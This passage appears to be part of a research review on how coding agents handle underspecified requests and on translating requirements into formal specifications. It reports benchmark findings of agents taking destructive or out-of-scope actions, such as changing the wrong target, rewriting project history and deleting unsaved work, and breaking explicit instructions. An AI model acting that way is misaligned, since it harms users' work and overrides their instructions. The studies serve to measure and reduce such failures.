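Unspoken needs are scarce in training text, which matters more when an agent can't ask about them. Breaux and Singhal warn that models are more likely to invent facts about rarely documented subjects, and that people trust text more when it is easy to read, whether or not it is true. Readers may therefore believe a need that a model made up.

However, many of these needs are common to most users, so other people have written them down. Projects also contain evidence of what users need. Liu and colleagues analysed 100 real exchanges between users and coding agents, and found that 56 per cent of the opening instructions left out something necessary. An agent could have inferred from the project 52 per cent of the useful requirements that users added later.

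The remaining needs are those that distinguish one company or group from others like it, and survey simulations did badly on those differences. These needs are also the hardest to check, because a simulated user's need has no source outside the model. An engineer can compare a requirement from the GDPR with its clause, or a goal from an interview with the words that suggested it.

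## When an agent should ask and when it should assume

An agent that has someone to ask can check a guess before acting on it. In SWE-Clar and ReqElicitGym, the agent's task was to ask questions in an interview. In everyday use, an agent more often gets a short request and has to decide whether to ask about it or start work. Asking about everything would use up the time the agent is supposed to save.

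### Gaps that matter and gaps that don't

A request is ambiguous when its words allow several reasonable readings, and incomplete when it omits something the agent needs. A task in *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both. In the full version, the user asks for the exact number of lines in a file. In the ambiguous version, the user asks for a suitable summary, which might be a line count or something else. In the incomplete version, the user identifies the file but doesn't say what to produce. The agent can offer a choice of readings when a request is ambiguous, but may need to ask an open question when it is incomplete.

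Many gaps of both kinds are harmless, like the unstated number of spaces in Balzer's message system. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks with three classes of gap. A gap is outcome-critical if the agent fails without the information, divergent if the agent produces something valid that the user didn't want, and benign if it succeeds anyway. Divergent gaps are easy to miss because the software works. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that took "pagination" to mean a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, when the developer wanted separate pages to click through.

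### A rule for asking

Decision theory treats a question as a way of buying information. The agent should ask when

L(guess) − L(answer) > c

L(guess) is the expected loss if the agent acts on its best guess now, L(answer) is the expected loss if it acts after hearing the answer, and c is the loss that asking itself causes.

Suppose the agent is 80 per cent sure that the developer wants endless scrolling, and a wrong guess would waste an hour's work. The expected loss from guessing is 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes. A clear answer would reduce that to zero and take three minutes of the developer's time, so asking saves nine minutes on average. The agent should guess only if the chance of being wrong is below 3/60, or 5 per cent.

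This calculation treats an hour of the agent's work as equal to an hour of the developer's. If the agent works overnight and the developer needs only five minutes to spot and explain the mistake, the expected loss is one minute and the agent should guess. Cheap, fast agents therefore have good reason to guess more often than a human contractor would, as long as somebody notices the mistakes.

### When a wrong guess cannot be undone

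Now suppose the developer asks the agent to delete the old database, two databases fit the description, and the agent is again 80 per cent sure which one is meant. Deleting the wrong one would destroy records that take 500 hours to re-create. The expected loss from guessing is 100 hours, while asking takes three minutes. Even at 99 per cent confidence, the expected loss is five hours. Since 500 hours is 30,000 minutes, guessing makes sense only if the chance of error is below one in 10,000. Probably no agent can judge its own confidence that finely, so requiring confirmation for every action of this kind is simpler.

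*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether agents become more careful as the stakes rise. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 tasks from DevOps, which combines developing software with releasing and running it. Typical tasks are deleting old code branches or rolling back a release. The researchers wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do.

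They tested three models in different harnesses, the programs that supply a model with tools and carry out its actions. Across the five combinations of model and harness, agents acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0 per cent when it would affect a shared or live system. No combination's rate differed between the two situations by more than five percentage points. By the rule above, agents should have asked much more often in the dangerous cases.

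The precision of the target made far more difference. When the instruction named a unique target, 67.9 per cent of the runs in which the agent acted were fully correct, and 9.6 per cent changed a wrong object. With the vaguest description of the target, 8.6 per cent were correct and 75.1 per cent changed a wrong object. Depending on the combination, agents went wrong or too far in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which they acted, which is 27 to 46 per cent of all runs. (The paper's abstract gives the higher figures as a share of all runs.)

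Agents did ask more as the target became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that when the target is unclear, an agent can see the candidates and ask which one is meant, whereas a warning that the system is live doesn't point to any missing fact. The harness also affected how often agents asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness but in 10.5 per cent in the open-source OpenCode. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38 to 45 per cent of runs, and DeepSeek V4 in 1.7 per cent.

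These rates don't predict how often real accidents happen. The researchers turned off the usual confirmation prompts, and an engineer in a real company would have other ways to identify the right target. Haiku and Codex-mini are also small models, so larger ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

### How often agents notice a gap

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can tell an incomplete request from a complete one. They had GPT-4o shorten 500 problem reports from open-source Python projects, removing much of the detail. Agents received either the full report or the shortened one, and a simulated user had the full report.

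The models almost never asked questions when the prompt didn't mention them. When told it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 still failed to ask for 44 per cent of the shortened reports, and it asked needlessly for 8 per cent of the full ones. Those rates fell to 18 and 3 per cent when the prompt described questions as critical to success. Llama 3.1 70B, once encouraged to ask, did so for nearly every report, shortened or full. Qwen 3 Coder never asked with any prompt.

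When it was required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had with the full reports. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and some may have been trained on the original problems. Qwen sometimes supplied the missing details from memory, which makes guessing look safer than it would be on private code.

Later models also vary widely in how often they ask. In May 2026 Gulati and colleagues tested three models on incomplete office tasks, running 100 sessions with each and providing a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. They call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems harsh, since every task had a gap and the rate alone doesn't show how many of the gaps were benign.

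Agents seem better at finding gaps when they know they should look. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) told eleven coding agents to ask for clarification of short programming problems. The questions in the agents' first replies covered between 77 and 87 per cent of the key points, with GPT5-Coder scoring highest. But every problem had a gap, so the test did not penalise agents that always asked.

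Research agents, which search the web and write long reports, also tend to go ahead without asking. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 in October 2026. When a question lacked details such as its period or region, the reports served the user's needs less well, and the agents often carried on even after noticing the gap. In the two systems whose citations the researchers checked, the sources supported the claims about as well as when the question included those details, so a reader who checked only the citations would not have noticed a wrong guess.

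### Six gaps compared

AM-Bench, also from October 2026, compares the effects of different gaps on the same 48 tasks. Each task has a full version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. Context means the sources and working details the agent needs, and constraints are limits on what it may do or open. AM-Bench tested DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3 in four harnesses, with 20,160 runs in total.

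Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how answers would have changed the results. When an agent asked a question during a run, they replaced that run's result with the same system's average result on the full version of the task.

| Gap | Finished the work | Finished within the constraints | Estimate with questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
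| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Missing information did more harm than ambiguity in all three areas. When constraints were missing, agents finished as often as with full instructions, but every finished run broke a rule. That is partly a result of the design, because the tasks include tools that reach protected data and the tests enforce a restriction the agent never received. Agents could still have asked what they were allowed to use, but they seldom did, so answering their questions would have added only about three points. A missing goal prompted many more questions, and answering them would have added 24 points. An agent can hardly overlook a missing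 goal, but nothing in a request shows that a prohibition has been left out.

*ClarEval* ranks the gaps differently. GPT-4o solved 89.0 per cent of the clear problems, but only 10.4 per cent when technical conditions were missing, 9.8 per cent when the goal was missing, and 6.7 per cent when a vague term had replaced a precise one. This is weak evidence that ambiguity is worse than missing information. The three low scores correspond to 17, 16 and 11 problems out of 164, so the ranking depends on a handful of problems. Replacing "sort" with a vague word such as "organise" also removes information, so the test doesn't measure the effect of ambiguity alone.

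### Questions that users can answer

A question that the user can't answer takes time without reducing the expected loss. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (April 2026) studied which questions about incomplete problem reports a user could realistically answer. They counted a question as answerable if the answer was missing from the shortened report but present in the full one. Users could supply an error message or a Python version, for example, but not the internal order in which parts of a program run.

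By this measure, only 37 per cent of GPT-5's questions were answerable. In the pagination example, a 37 per cent chance of a useful answer reduces the question's value from 12 minutes to about 4.4, which is still more than the three minutes it takes. If the agent's guess had only a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the value would be 2.2 minutes and the agent should not ask. The measure is probably too strict, since a real user could often run a command and report the result.

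The researchers also estimated which kinds of missing information reduced success most. For the coding model Seed OSS 36B, the largest effect came from missing error messages and similar details of the failure, although the margins of uncertainty overlapped. They argue that the most useful information is not what people most often leave out, but the paper's text and table disagree about what people most often leave out. The text gives expected behaviour as the most common omission, at 65 per cent of incomplete reports, while the table gives that figure for error information. If the table is right, the most common omission is also the one estimated to do the most harm.

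They then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask answerable questions about the information that mattered most. On 250 reports, Seed OSS solved 22.4 per cent without questions and 41.6 per cent with the full reports. CLARITI's questions raised the rate to 36.8 per cent, and GPT-5's to 35.6 per cent. CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per report, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. When the researchers left answerability out of the training, the success rate was 24.4 per cent, barely better than not asking, possibly because the extra text distracted the coding model.

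An agent should also avoid asking what it can find out for itself. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions per report. Qwen 3 Coder, when required to ask, immediately asked roughly six, including some it could have answered by reading the code, and learned only slightly more.

### How long a question can wait

Exploring first delays the question, and an answer loses value as the work proceeds. Gulati and colleagues express this as a limit:

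V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

V(t) is the value of the answer at time t, and C(t) is the share of the actions taken so far that depend on the missing information. In the pagination example, V(0) is 12 minutes. Once C reaches 0.8, the answer can save at most 2.4 minutes, so a three-minute question is no longer worth asking.

They tested the idea by supplying the missing information at set points in a task, whether or not the agent asked. They measured the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. On a set of short tasks that call various online tools, this chance was 0.40 when the agent never learned the missing goal and 0.80 when it had full instructions. Supplying the goal a tenth of the way through gave 0.78, but supplying it at three-tenths gave 0.50, and at seven-tenths it no longer helped. A missing input, such as which data to use, could be supplied later and still help slightly.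 Supplying it at the halfway point gave 0.36, compared with 0.33 without it.

Some of these averages come from only a few tasks, and the pattern isn't universal. In a test on code repair, constraints supplied nine-tenths of the way through still gave 0.68, compared with 0.56 without them, which contradicts the abstract's claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

An agent should therefore settle the goal almost at once, but it can look for inputs before asking about them. Reading files commits it to very little, so a brief search before the first question does no harm. The models that asked questions in the May 2026 sessions waited much longer. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first at 50 per cent.

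### Complaints from real sessions

Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 real sessions with Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and other coding agents, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They used GPT-5.4 to identify 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 27 per cent of these, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. An underspecified instruction contributed to 44 per cent of the misreadings, or about 12 per cent of all episodes. The cause labels are uncertain, since GPT-5.4's labels matched those of human experts on only 72 per cent of a sample.

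Questions could have prevented many of those misreadings, but the most common complaint, in 38 per cent of episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction. Better questions won't help if the agent ignores the answers. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), which supplied part of Tang and colleagues' data, an agent kept changing the wrong setting of an animation after the user had corrected it.

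In 90.5 per cent of episodes, the agent's mistake only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, and in another 8.4 per cent the damage was easy to reverse. The damage was hard to reverse in only 11 episodes, such as when an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. These figures support letting agents guess in ordinary coding, but only with a developer watching, because in 91 per cent of the episodes that visibly ended in a fix, the developer had to object first.

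### Fewer interruptions

People use agents so that they don't have to supervise every step, and frequent questions can defeat that purpose. Some of the developers in Tang and colleagues' sessions had told the agent not to ask for confirmation, and objected when it did. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93 per cent of its permission prompts. Most of the approved actions may well have been harmless, but if people approve without reading, the prompts don't reduce the expected loss.

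The agent can instead state its assumption and carry on. In the pagination example, suppose that reading the assumption takes half a minute and the developer corrects a wrong one after ten minutes of work. The expected time lost is 0.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.5 minutes, slightly less than the three minutes for a question. If the developer doesn't read the assumption until the work is finished, the expected loss rises to 12.5 minutes. None of these studies directly compared stated assumptions with questions. The agent also has to detect that it has made an assumption, and in the *Ambig-SWE* tests most models were poor at detecting gaps.

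An agent can also choose a default that is easy to reverse, such as archiving a database instead of deleting it, or editing a separate copy of the code. If undoing a wrong guess takes five minutes, a 20 per cent chance of error wastes one minute on average, so the agent doesn't need to ask. This works less well on live systems, where a change to traffic routing affects users immediately. In UnderSpecBench, agents exceeded the intended scope in 60 per cent of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77 per cent on infrastructure tasks, compared with 16 per cent on release management tasks.

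The remaining questions take less time if the agent asks them together. If two of the three minutes per question go on the interruption and one on the answer, three questions take nine minutes when asked separately but five in one message. Li, Wu and Chang found that GPT5-Coder tended to group its questions and settled each missing detail after 1.5 turns on average, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked one thing at a time and took 2.4. Grouping suits questions about the goal, which the agent should ask early anyway, but the agent can't ask in advance about a danger that appears only during the work.

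An agent still has to stop and ask before taking an action that cannot be undone or that exceeds its authority during AI development. Ji and colleagues recommend that the harness require confirmation for irreversible or far-reaching actions, and that the operating system block the most dangerous ones. A developer who tells an agent to stop asking for confirmation is probably thinking of routine edits, so the agent shouldn't take that as permission to delete unsaved work.

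## Translating ordinary language into formal specifications

Whether an agent asks for requirements, infers them or assumes them, it usually ends up with them in ordinary language. A machine can't check a program against them until someone translates them into a formal language, which gives them an exact meaning. Language models can draft that translation in seconds, without the hand-written rules used in the 1970s. Their drafts nearly always follow the formal language's grammar, but they preserve the original meaning much less reliably.

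### From one test to a whole language

A formal specification can cover a single case or everything a program does. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) ranks specifications by how much they cover, using the example of a request to remove the duplicates from a list of numbers. The request can mean keeping one copy of each number, so that `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` becomes `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives `[1, 3, 4]`. A language model typically writes code for the first meaning, which is wrong if the user wanted the second.

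The simplest formal specification is a test, which pairs one input with its expected output. If the expected output for the list above is `[1, 3, 4]`, the test rules out the first reading. But a program that returned `[1, 3, 4]` for every input would also pass.

An *assertion* is a condition that the program checks as it runs, on whatever input arrives. A *precondition* is a condition on the input, and a *postcondition* is a condition on the result. The two readings need different postconditions:

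| Reading | Postcondition | Output for `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one copy of each number | The result contains exactly the numbers that occur in the input, once each | `[1, 2, 3, 4]` |
| Drop every repeated number | The result contains exactly the numbers that occur once in the input, once each | `[1, 3, 4]` |

Lahiri writes the second postcondition as two lines of code. One requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input, and the other requires every number that occurs exactly once in the input to be in the result. The result `[1, 1, 3, 4]` satisfies both lines because they count occurrences only in the input. The words "once each" in the table rule out the repeated 1. They still leave the order unspecified, so `[4, 3, 1]` would be acceptable. Under the first reading, someone who cares about order also has to choose whether to keep the first 2, which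 gives `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, or the last, which gives `[1, 3, 2, 4]`.

Assertions catch mistakes only on inputs that occur, whereas a *logical contract* covers every input that meets the precondition. The developer writes the contract in a language such as Dafny or Verus, and a verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies it before the code runs. The proof usually also requires annotations such as loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time the program goes round a loop. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) points out that even a method that evaluates a quadratic function may need more lines of annotation than of code.

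*Domain-specific languages* are at the far end of Lahiri's range. Each is a notation for one kind of problem, in which a specification is complete enough for a tool to generate the program. SQL comes close to this for queries. In SQL, `SELECT DISTINCT` keeps one copy of each number, while grouping equal numbers and selecting the groups of size one gives the other reading, which keeps only the numbers that appear once. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system that translates the written standards for network messages into a language named 3D. A compiler then produces the code that reads those messages, along with a proof that the code is correct. 3DGen has done this for 20 standard formats, including the one that computers use to look up web addresses.

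A specification can be useful long before it is complete. In a 2024 study that Lahiri co-wrote, language models generated postconditions from descriptions of Java functions. He reports that these caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real faults from large projects, including some that the older tool Daikon had missed. That is a decent result for checks that take almost no effort to generate, though it would be poor for a complete specification. The models were from GPT-4's generation, so current ones would probably catch more.

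### When the button is pressed, the door opens

A lift controller keeps running, unlike a program that removes duplicates and then stops. Its requirements concern when events should happen. Engineers often write such requirements in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The most common kind, linear temporal logic (LTL), treats time as an endless sequence of steps. In LTL, G means "at every step from now on", F means "at this step or some later one" and X means "at the next step".

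The sentence "when the button is pressed, the door opens" doesn't specify how soon the door must open. Each possible timing requirement gives a different formula, and each formula still allows some bad behaviour by the controller.

| How soon | Formula | What a bad controller could do |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually | G(pressed → F open) | Open the door next week |
| At the next step | G(pressed → X open) | Wait an hour, if a "step" can last that long |
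| Within five seconds | G(pressed → F≤5 open) | Make every passenger wait 4.9 seconds |

No test can show that a controller breaks the first formula, because however long the passenger has waited, the door may still open later. What the second requires depends on how much time passes between steps, which the formula doesn't specify. If the controller takes a thousand steps a second, no real door could open fast enough, but if the model moves to a new step only when something changes, an hour might pass before the next one. The third formula needs a clock as well as a sequence of steps, so it belongs to metric temporal logic, an extension of LTL.

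A controller that held the door open permanently would satisfy all three, since none limits when the door may be open. So would a controller that opened the door for an instant and shut it on the passenger, or opened it between floors. If "pressed" means the signal the controller registers rather than the physical press, the controller could even comply by never registering a press. The person who wrote the sentence would probably reject all of these behaviours and be surprised at having to rule them out explicitly.

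### How current systems translate

Two systems from 2026 cover most of the process between them. Roughly, the steps are:

1. A language model splits a description into atomic requirements, each of which makes a single claim.
2. The model sets aside requirements that the target language can't express.
3. The model translates each remaining requirement into a formula, often with examples of earlier translations to follow.
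4. A parser, which checks grammar, returns any errors to the model for repair.
5. A solver, a program that searches for a way to make a set of formulas true together, reports contradictions between requirements.

In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) focused on the first three steps. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to translate descriptions of robots that work with people, such as one that delivers coffee, into queries for the tool UPPAAL. UPPAAL runs a model of the robots many times to estimate the probability that a condition becomes true within a set time.

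Gemini missed 28 of the 71 requirements that the researchers had written out by hand from three descriptions. It often left out conditions that a reader takes for granted, such as that a task must end or that the system must detect a failure. For one description, it omitted battery charge and human fatigue entirely. It also added plausible requirements that the text didn't contain, such as a safe following distance.

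The filter for the second step did better, sorting 63 of the 71 requirements correctly and wrongly discarding only three of the 52 that UPPAAL could check. Some requirements fail at this step because of how the researchers modelled the robots, not because of how the requirements are worded. For example, the model can't represent physical damage, so no query can refer to it.

In the third step, UPPAAL accepted 69 of 72 queries as well formed. Of these, 25 were identical to the researchers' own, and a language model acting as judge accepted another 31 as equivalent, for a reported accuracy of 77.8 per cent. That total depends heavily on the factory scenario, where the judge accepted all 25 queries that differed from the researchers' versions. In the other two scenarios it accepted only 6 out of 19. Gemini may have found valid alternatives in the factory, where a query can check either a robot's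 position or whether its task is complete. The judge may also have accepted queries that were not equivalent.

Tagliaferro and colleagues gave each step the correct output of the previous step, so they did not measure the whole chain. If the errors were independent, the chain would succeed about 44 per cent of the time (0.61 × 0.94 × 0.78). More than half of the failures would be requirements that were not extracted from the prose.

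The other system, LTLGuard (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026), starts from individual requirements. It uses small models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so that companies can formalise confidential requirements on their own computers. For each sentence, LTLGuard finds similar ones among 137 translated examples and adds them to the prompt. As the model writes, another component blocks any symbol that would break the grammar of LTL. The parser returns any remaining errors.

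The solver then looks for a sequence of steps that satisfies all the formulas. Andresel and colleagues entered three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The first two can both hold if the system never receives a request. The third rules that out, so the solver reported a contradiction.

When the researchers reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", the model mistranslated it as "no request is ever made". The solver again reported a contradiction, this time with the third requirement, that some request will be made. An engineer who traced the conflict would have found the mistake. Without the third requirement, the mistranslation would have contradicted nothing and the solver would have accepted it.

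### Why well-formed formulas outnumber right ones

Tests of both systems show the same gap between form and meaning.

| Model and test | Well formed | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B alone, 70 LTL requirements | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Mistral-7B with LTLGuard, same requirements | 92.8% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B with LTLGuard, 36 hard requirements | 97.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 72 UPPAAL queries | 95.8% | 77.8% |

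An LTL formula counts as right if it is logically equivalent to the one the researchers expected. The last row includes the judge's decisions. The third row comes from a run in which Andresel and colleagues had removed examples that closely resembled the test sentences. With those examples left in, Qwen got 75 per cent right.

Getting a formula's form right is easier than getting its meaning right, because a machine can check form. A parser applies the same rules to every formula, and the model can use its error messages to make repairs. But a parser can't check whether a formula matches what the writer intended. It would accept a formula meaning "the door opens next week" even if the writer meant "the door opens within five seconds".

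A model that produces more well-formed formulas does not necessarily produce more correct ones. When Andresel and colleagues gave Qwen the grammar and blocked ungrammatical output, but supplied no examples, the share of well-formed formulas rose from 95.7 to 97.1 per cent, while the share with the right meaning fell from 68.5 to 50 per cent. Adding examples raised the share with the right meaning to 75.7 per cent.

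Some of the formulas marked wrong are clear mistakes. One version of LTLGuard translated "no message is left undelivered" as a formula that requires delivery to be true at every step, even before anyone has sent a message. Others are defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. The model translated "the system shall eventually reach a safe state" as F safe, which requires the system to reach a safe state at least once. The expected formula was GF safe, which requires it to keep returning to a safe state for ever. When the researchers accepted plausible alternatives like this on the hard set, Qwen's score rose from 50 to 63.9 per cent.

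The examples that LTLGuard retrieves can determine how it interprets an ambiguous requirement. For instance, "Whenever a and b do not hold" may mean that both are false or that at least one is. When LTLGuard's collection included a nearly identical sentence, it followed the interpretation stored with that sentence. Without that example, it chose the other interpretation. When the researchers changed the stored formula, the translation changed too. A company could use this to record how its own engineers use a phrase, but an example taken from a textbook would influence the translation just as strongly.

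People can supply what the sentence leaves out. On the same 36 hard requirements, nl2spec, an earlier system built on OpenAI's Codex, got 44.4 per cent right on its own and 58.3 per cent with suitable examples. Once users could correct the translation of individual phrases, it reached 86.1 per cent. Codex dates from the early 2020s, so machines can now do better than the first two figures. But the gain from corrections came from people who knew, or could decide, which reading to adopt, and a better model would not necessarily choose the same one.

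Results for other formal languages are scattered. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on checking the plans of AI agents, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into a planning language had the right meaning. This range comes from a single benchmark and may not describe current models, since the survey includes studies from as far back as 2022.

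### Specifications with proofs attached

A model that can write a specification, a program and a proof that they match would cover both formalisation and verification. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,006 programming-contest problems, with code in Rust and specifications and proofs in Verus. The models had one attempt at each task. GPT-5.5 did best overall:

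| Task | GPT-5.5's success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the code from the description | 97.5% |
| Write the specification from the description | 57.2% |
| Prove that given code meets a given specification | 13.8% |
| Do all three from the description | 6.8% |

The gap between code and specification was wider for other models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95.4 per cent on code and 27.2 per cent on specifications, and the small open model Qwen 3.6 scored 82.5 and 0.4 per cent. To pass, a specification had to accept the same inputs as the experts' version, accept the correct outputs in the test suite, and reject the incorrect ones. A typical problem had about 2,600 incorrect outputs.

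The benchmark's builders made mistakes in their own specifications, even though contest problems should be easy to formalise because their descriptions already include exact limits and examples. The builders' tests exposed 60 postconditions that accepted wrong outputs. In one problem, the task is to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, and the original specification would have accepted −9 and −8 as positions.

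The low score for proofs is already out of date. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the benchmark's specifications and code into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 then proved all 1,325 resulting theorems in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each. The researchers work for the company that makes the verifier. Their agents could revise a proof after errors, so the result isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's single attempts. Still, Lean checked every proof, so there is little doubt that agents can now write proofs like these.

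Those agents started from specifications that experts had written, as did most similar successful systems. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) reports a system that produced verified code for 176 of the 189 tasks in the VERINA benchmark, against 149 for Claude Code and 136 for Codex, but every task came with its specification. *P3* (2026) compares eight benchmarks and finds that only two also require the model to write the specification. Specification scores therefore come from fewer and older evaluations than proof scores. Current agents can run a draft against tests and revise it, so they would probably beat 57 per cent.

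A more recent paper, *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5.6 Sol on VERINA's descriptions in four set-ups. Lean accepted the form of the resulting specification for between 85 and 96 per cent of the tasks. But errors in the software that ran the behavioural tests spoiled many of the other results, so the experiment doesn't establish how many specifications were right.

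Nair and colleagues also built a specification by hand to show how misleading a high score can be. Its postcondition accepted every correct output and rejected every incorrect one in the tests, but its precondition excluded all the inputs the program was supposed to handle. A contract for removing duplicates would have the same flaw if it applied only to lists with fewer than zero numbers. Any program would satisfy it, because no such list exists and the postcondition would never apply.

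Specifications can also be too weak for ordinary inputs. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification requires only that the answer isn't negative. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the method correctly returns 462, but a program that always returned 0 would also pass verification. The benchmark that included this specification had labelled it strong. Among the benchmark's single-method files, Silva and colleagues proved that 70.2 per cent of the specifications labelled strong allow more than one output for some input. That isn't always a fault, since a user may not care, for example, about the order of a list.

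### Requirements that resist formalisation

Some requirements have no obvious formula even when everyone understands the sentence. A customer may want a screen that looks uncluttered. A developer could formalise this as "at most seven items per screen", and a program could check it, but a screen with six items would pass even if it looked cluttered. A panel of users could give better evidence, but the specification would then refer to people's judgement instead of replacing it with a rule.

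Fairness has several exact definitions, and they can conflict. Suppose a bank wants its lending program to treat two towns fairly. Each town has 100 applicants, of whom 60 would repay in one and 30 in the other. A program that predicted repayment perfectly, and lent to exactly those who would repay, would treat those people equally in both towns, but it would approve 60 per cent of applicants from one town and 30 per cent from the other. Equal treatment of people who would repay and equal approval rates are both easy to write as formulas that a machine could check, but someone at the bank has to decide which one "fairly" means.

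People often choose words such as "reasonable" to postpone a decision. If a contract requires a coffee robot to make a reasonable effort to deliver, an engineer can turn that into three attempts in ten minutes. This rule is useful to the programmer, but the parties never agreed to it. They may have chosen the vaguer word so that someone could judge each case later, knowing whether the corridor was blocked or the customer had gone home. The fixed rule removes that flexibility, as would replacing the GDPR's "without undue delay" with a 30-day limit.

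For other software, it isn't yet clear what form a specification should take. Lahiri asks what a postcondition would mean for a program that responds to events arriving at unpredictable times, or one that trains a machine-learning model. Most of the evidence for automatic formalisation comes from small functions with a definite input and output, where that difficulty doesn't arise.

### Structured English

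An older approach avoids much of the ambiguity by restricting what people may write. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) accepts English sentences built from fixed fields, which state the component responsible, the response it must make and, optionally, the mode, triggering condition and timing. The lift requirement might read "when button_pressed the controller shall within 5 seconds satisfy door_open". FRET converts the sentence into temporal logic by fixed rules.

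In FRET, the same sentence always gives the same formula, which free text doesn't guarantee. In the LTLGuard tests, "requests are not granted" and "no request shall be granted" led to different formulas, one right and one wrong. FRET's timing field also prompts the writer to consider when something must happen, which is easy to overlook in free text. The writer can still leave the field empty, in which case FRET takes the timing to be "eventually", and a door that opens a week later would meet the requirement.

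To write requirements in structured English, people have to learn which sentences the tool accepts and exactly what its words mean. Structured English suits the engineers who will use the result, but free text is better for the stakeholders who know what they need. Analysts who used the Requirements Apprentice had to learn something similar.

A language model can now draft the structured sentence, and fixed rules can then translate it into the formula. Tagliaferro and colleagues describe two earlier systems that work roughly this way, with an intermediate notation between the English and the logic. The model can still misread the original text, but its interpretation is in a form that people can read without knowing temporal logic. Other tools only organise requirements under headings for a coding agent. Lahiri points out that the text under those headings is still informal, so no machine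 can check the code against it.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a system with a structured language built for a single field. It deals with Ansible, a language administrators use to configure many computers at once. The user confirms a formal query that reads much like English, and a verifier checks the generated code against it. The query can be short because the field is narrow. A request to install a Python package looks the same for every computer, but the correct command and package name differ between versions of Linux, and language models often got them wrong. On 21 tasks, the verifier accepted correct programs in 83 per cent of cases and caught incorrect ones in 92 per cent.

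Even in this narrow field, requests can be incomplete. A request to create a file at a certain location doesn't specify the file's contents, its owner or who may read it. If the user cares about these details, a query that faithfully matches the request would allow programs that the user would reject. The verifier doesn't check whether the query is what the user wanted, so a user who approves it without noticing the omissions can receive a program that passes every check but makes a private file readable to everyone.

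## Checking that a specification says what was meant

If a user approves a specification without noticing what it leaves out, no later check of the program will reveal the gap. Machines can find many faults before a user sees the specification, either by examining the specification alone or by comparing it with examples of correct behaviour. But the usual view is that only the user can say whether it describes what they want.

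### Requirements that cannot all hold

Suppose a lift door must open within five seconds of a button press and must stay shut while the car is moving. A solver that looks for any sequence of events satisfying both requirements will easily find one in which nobody presses the button during a ride. The conflict between the requirements appears only when an engineer adds a situation that is bound to occur, such as a press at the start of a ten-second ride.

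The solver then gives each second a variable that is true if the door is open. The first requirement becomes "open at 0, or open at 1, ..., or open at 5". The second requirement makes all six variables false, because the car is moving throughout. The solver crosses off the first requirement's six options one by one until none are left, then reports that the statements can't all be true.

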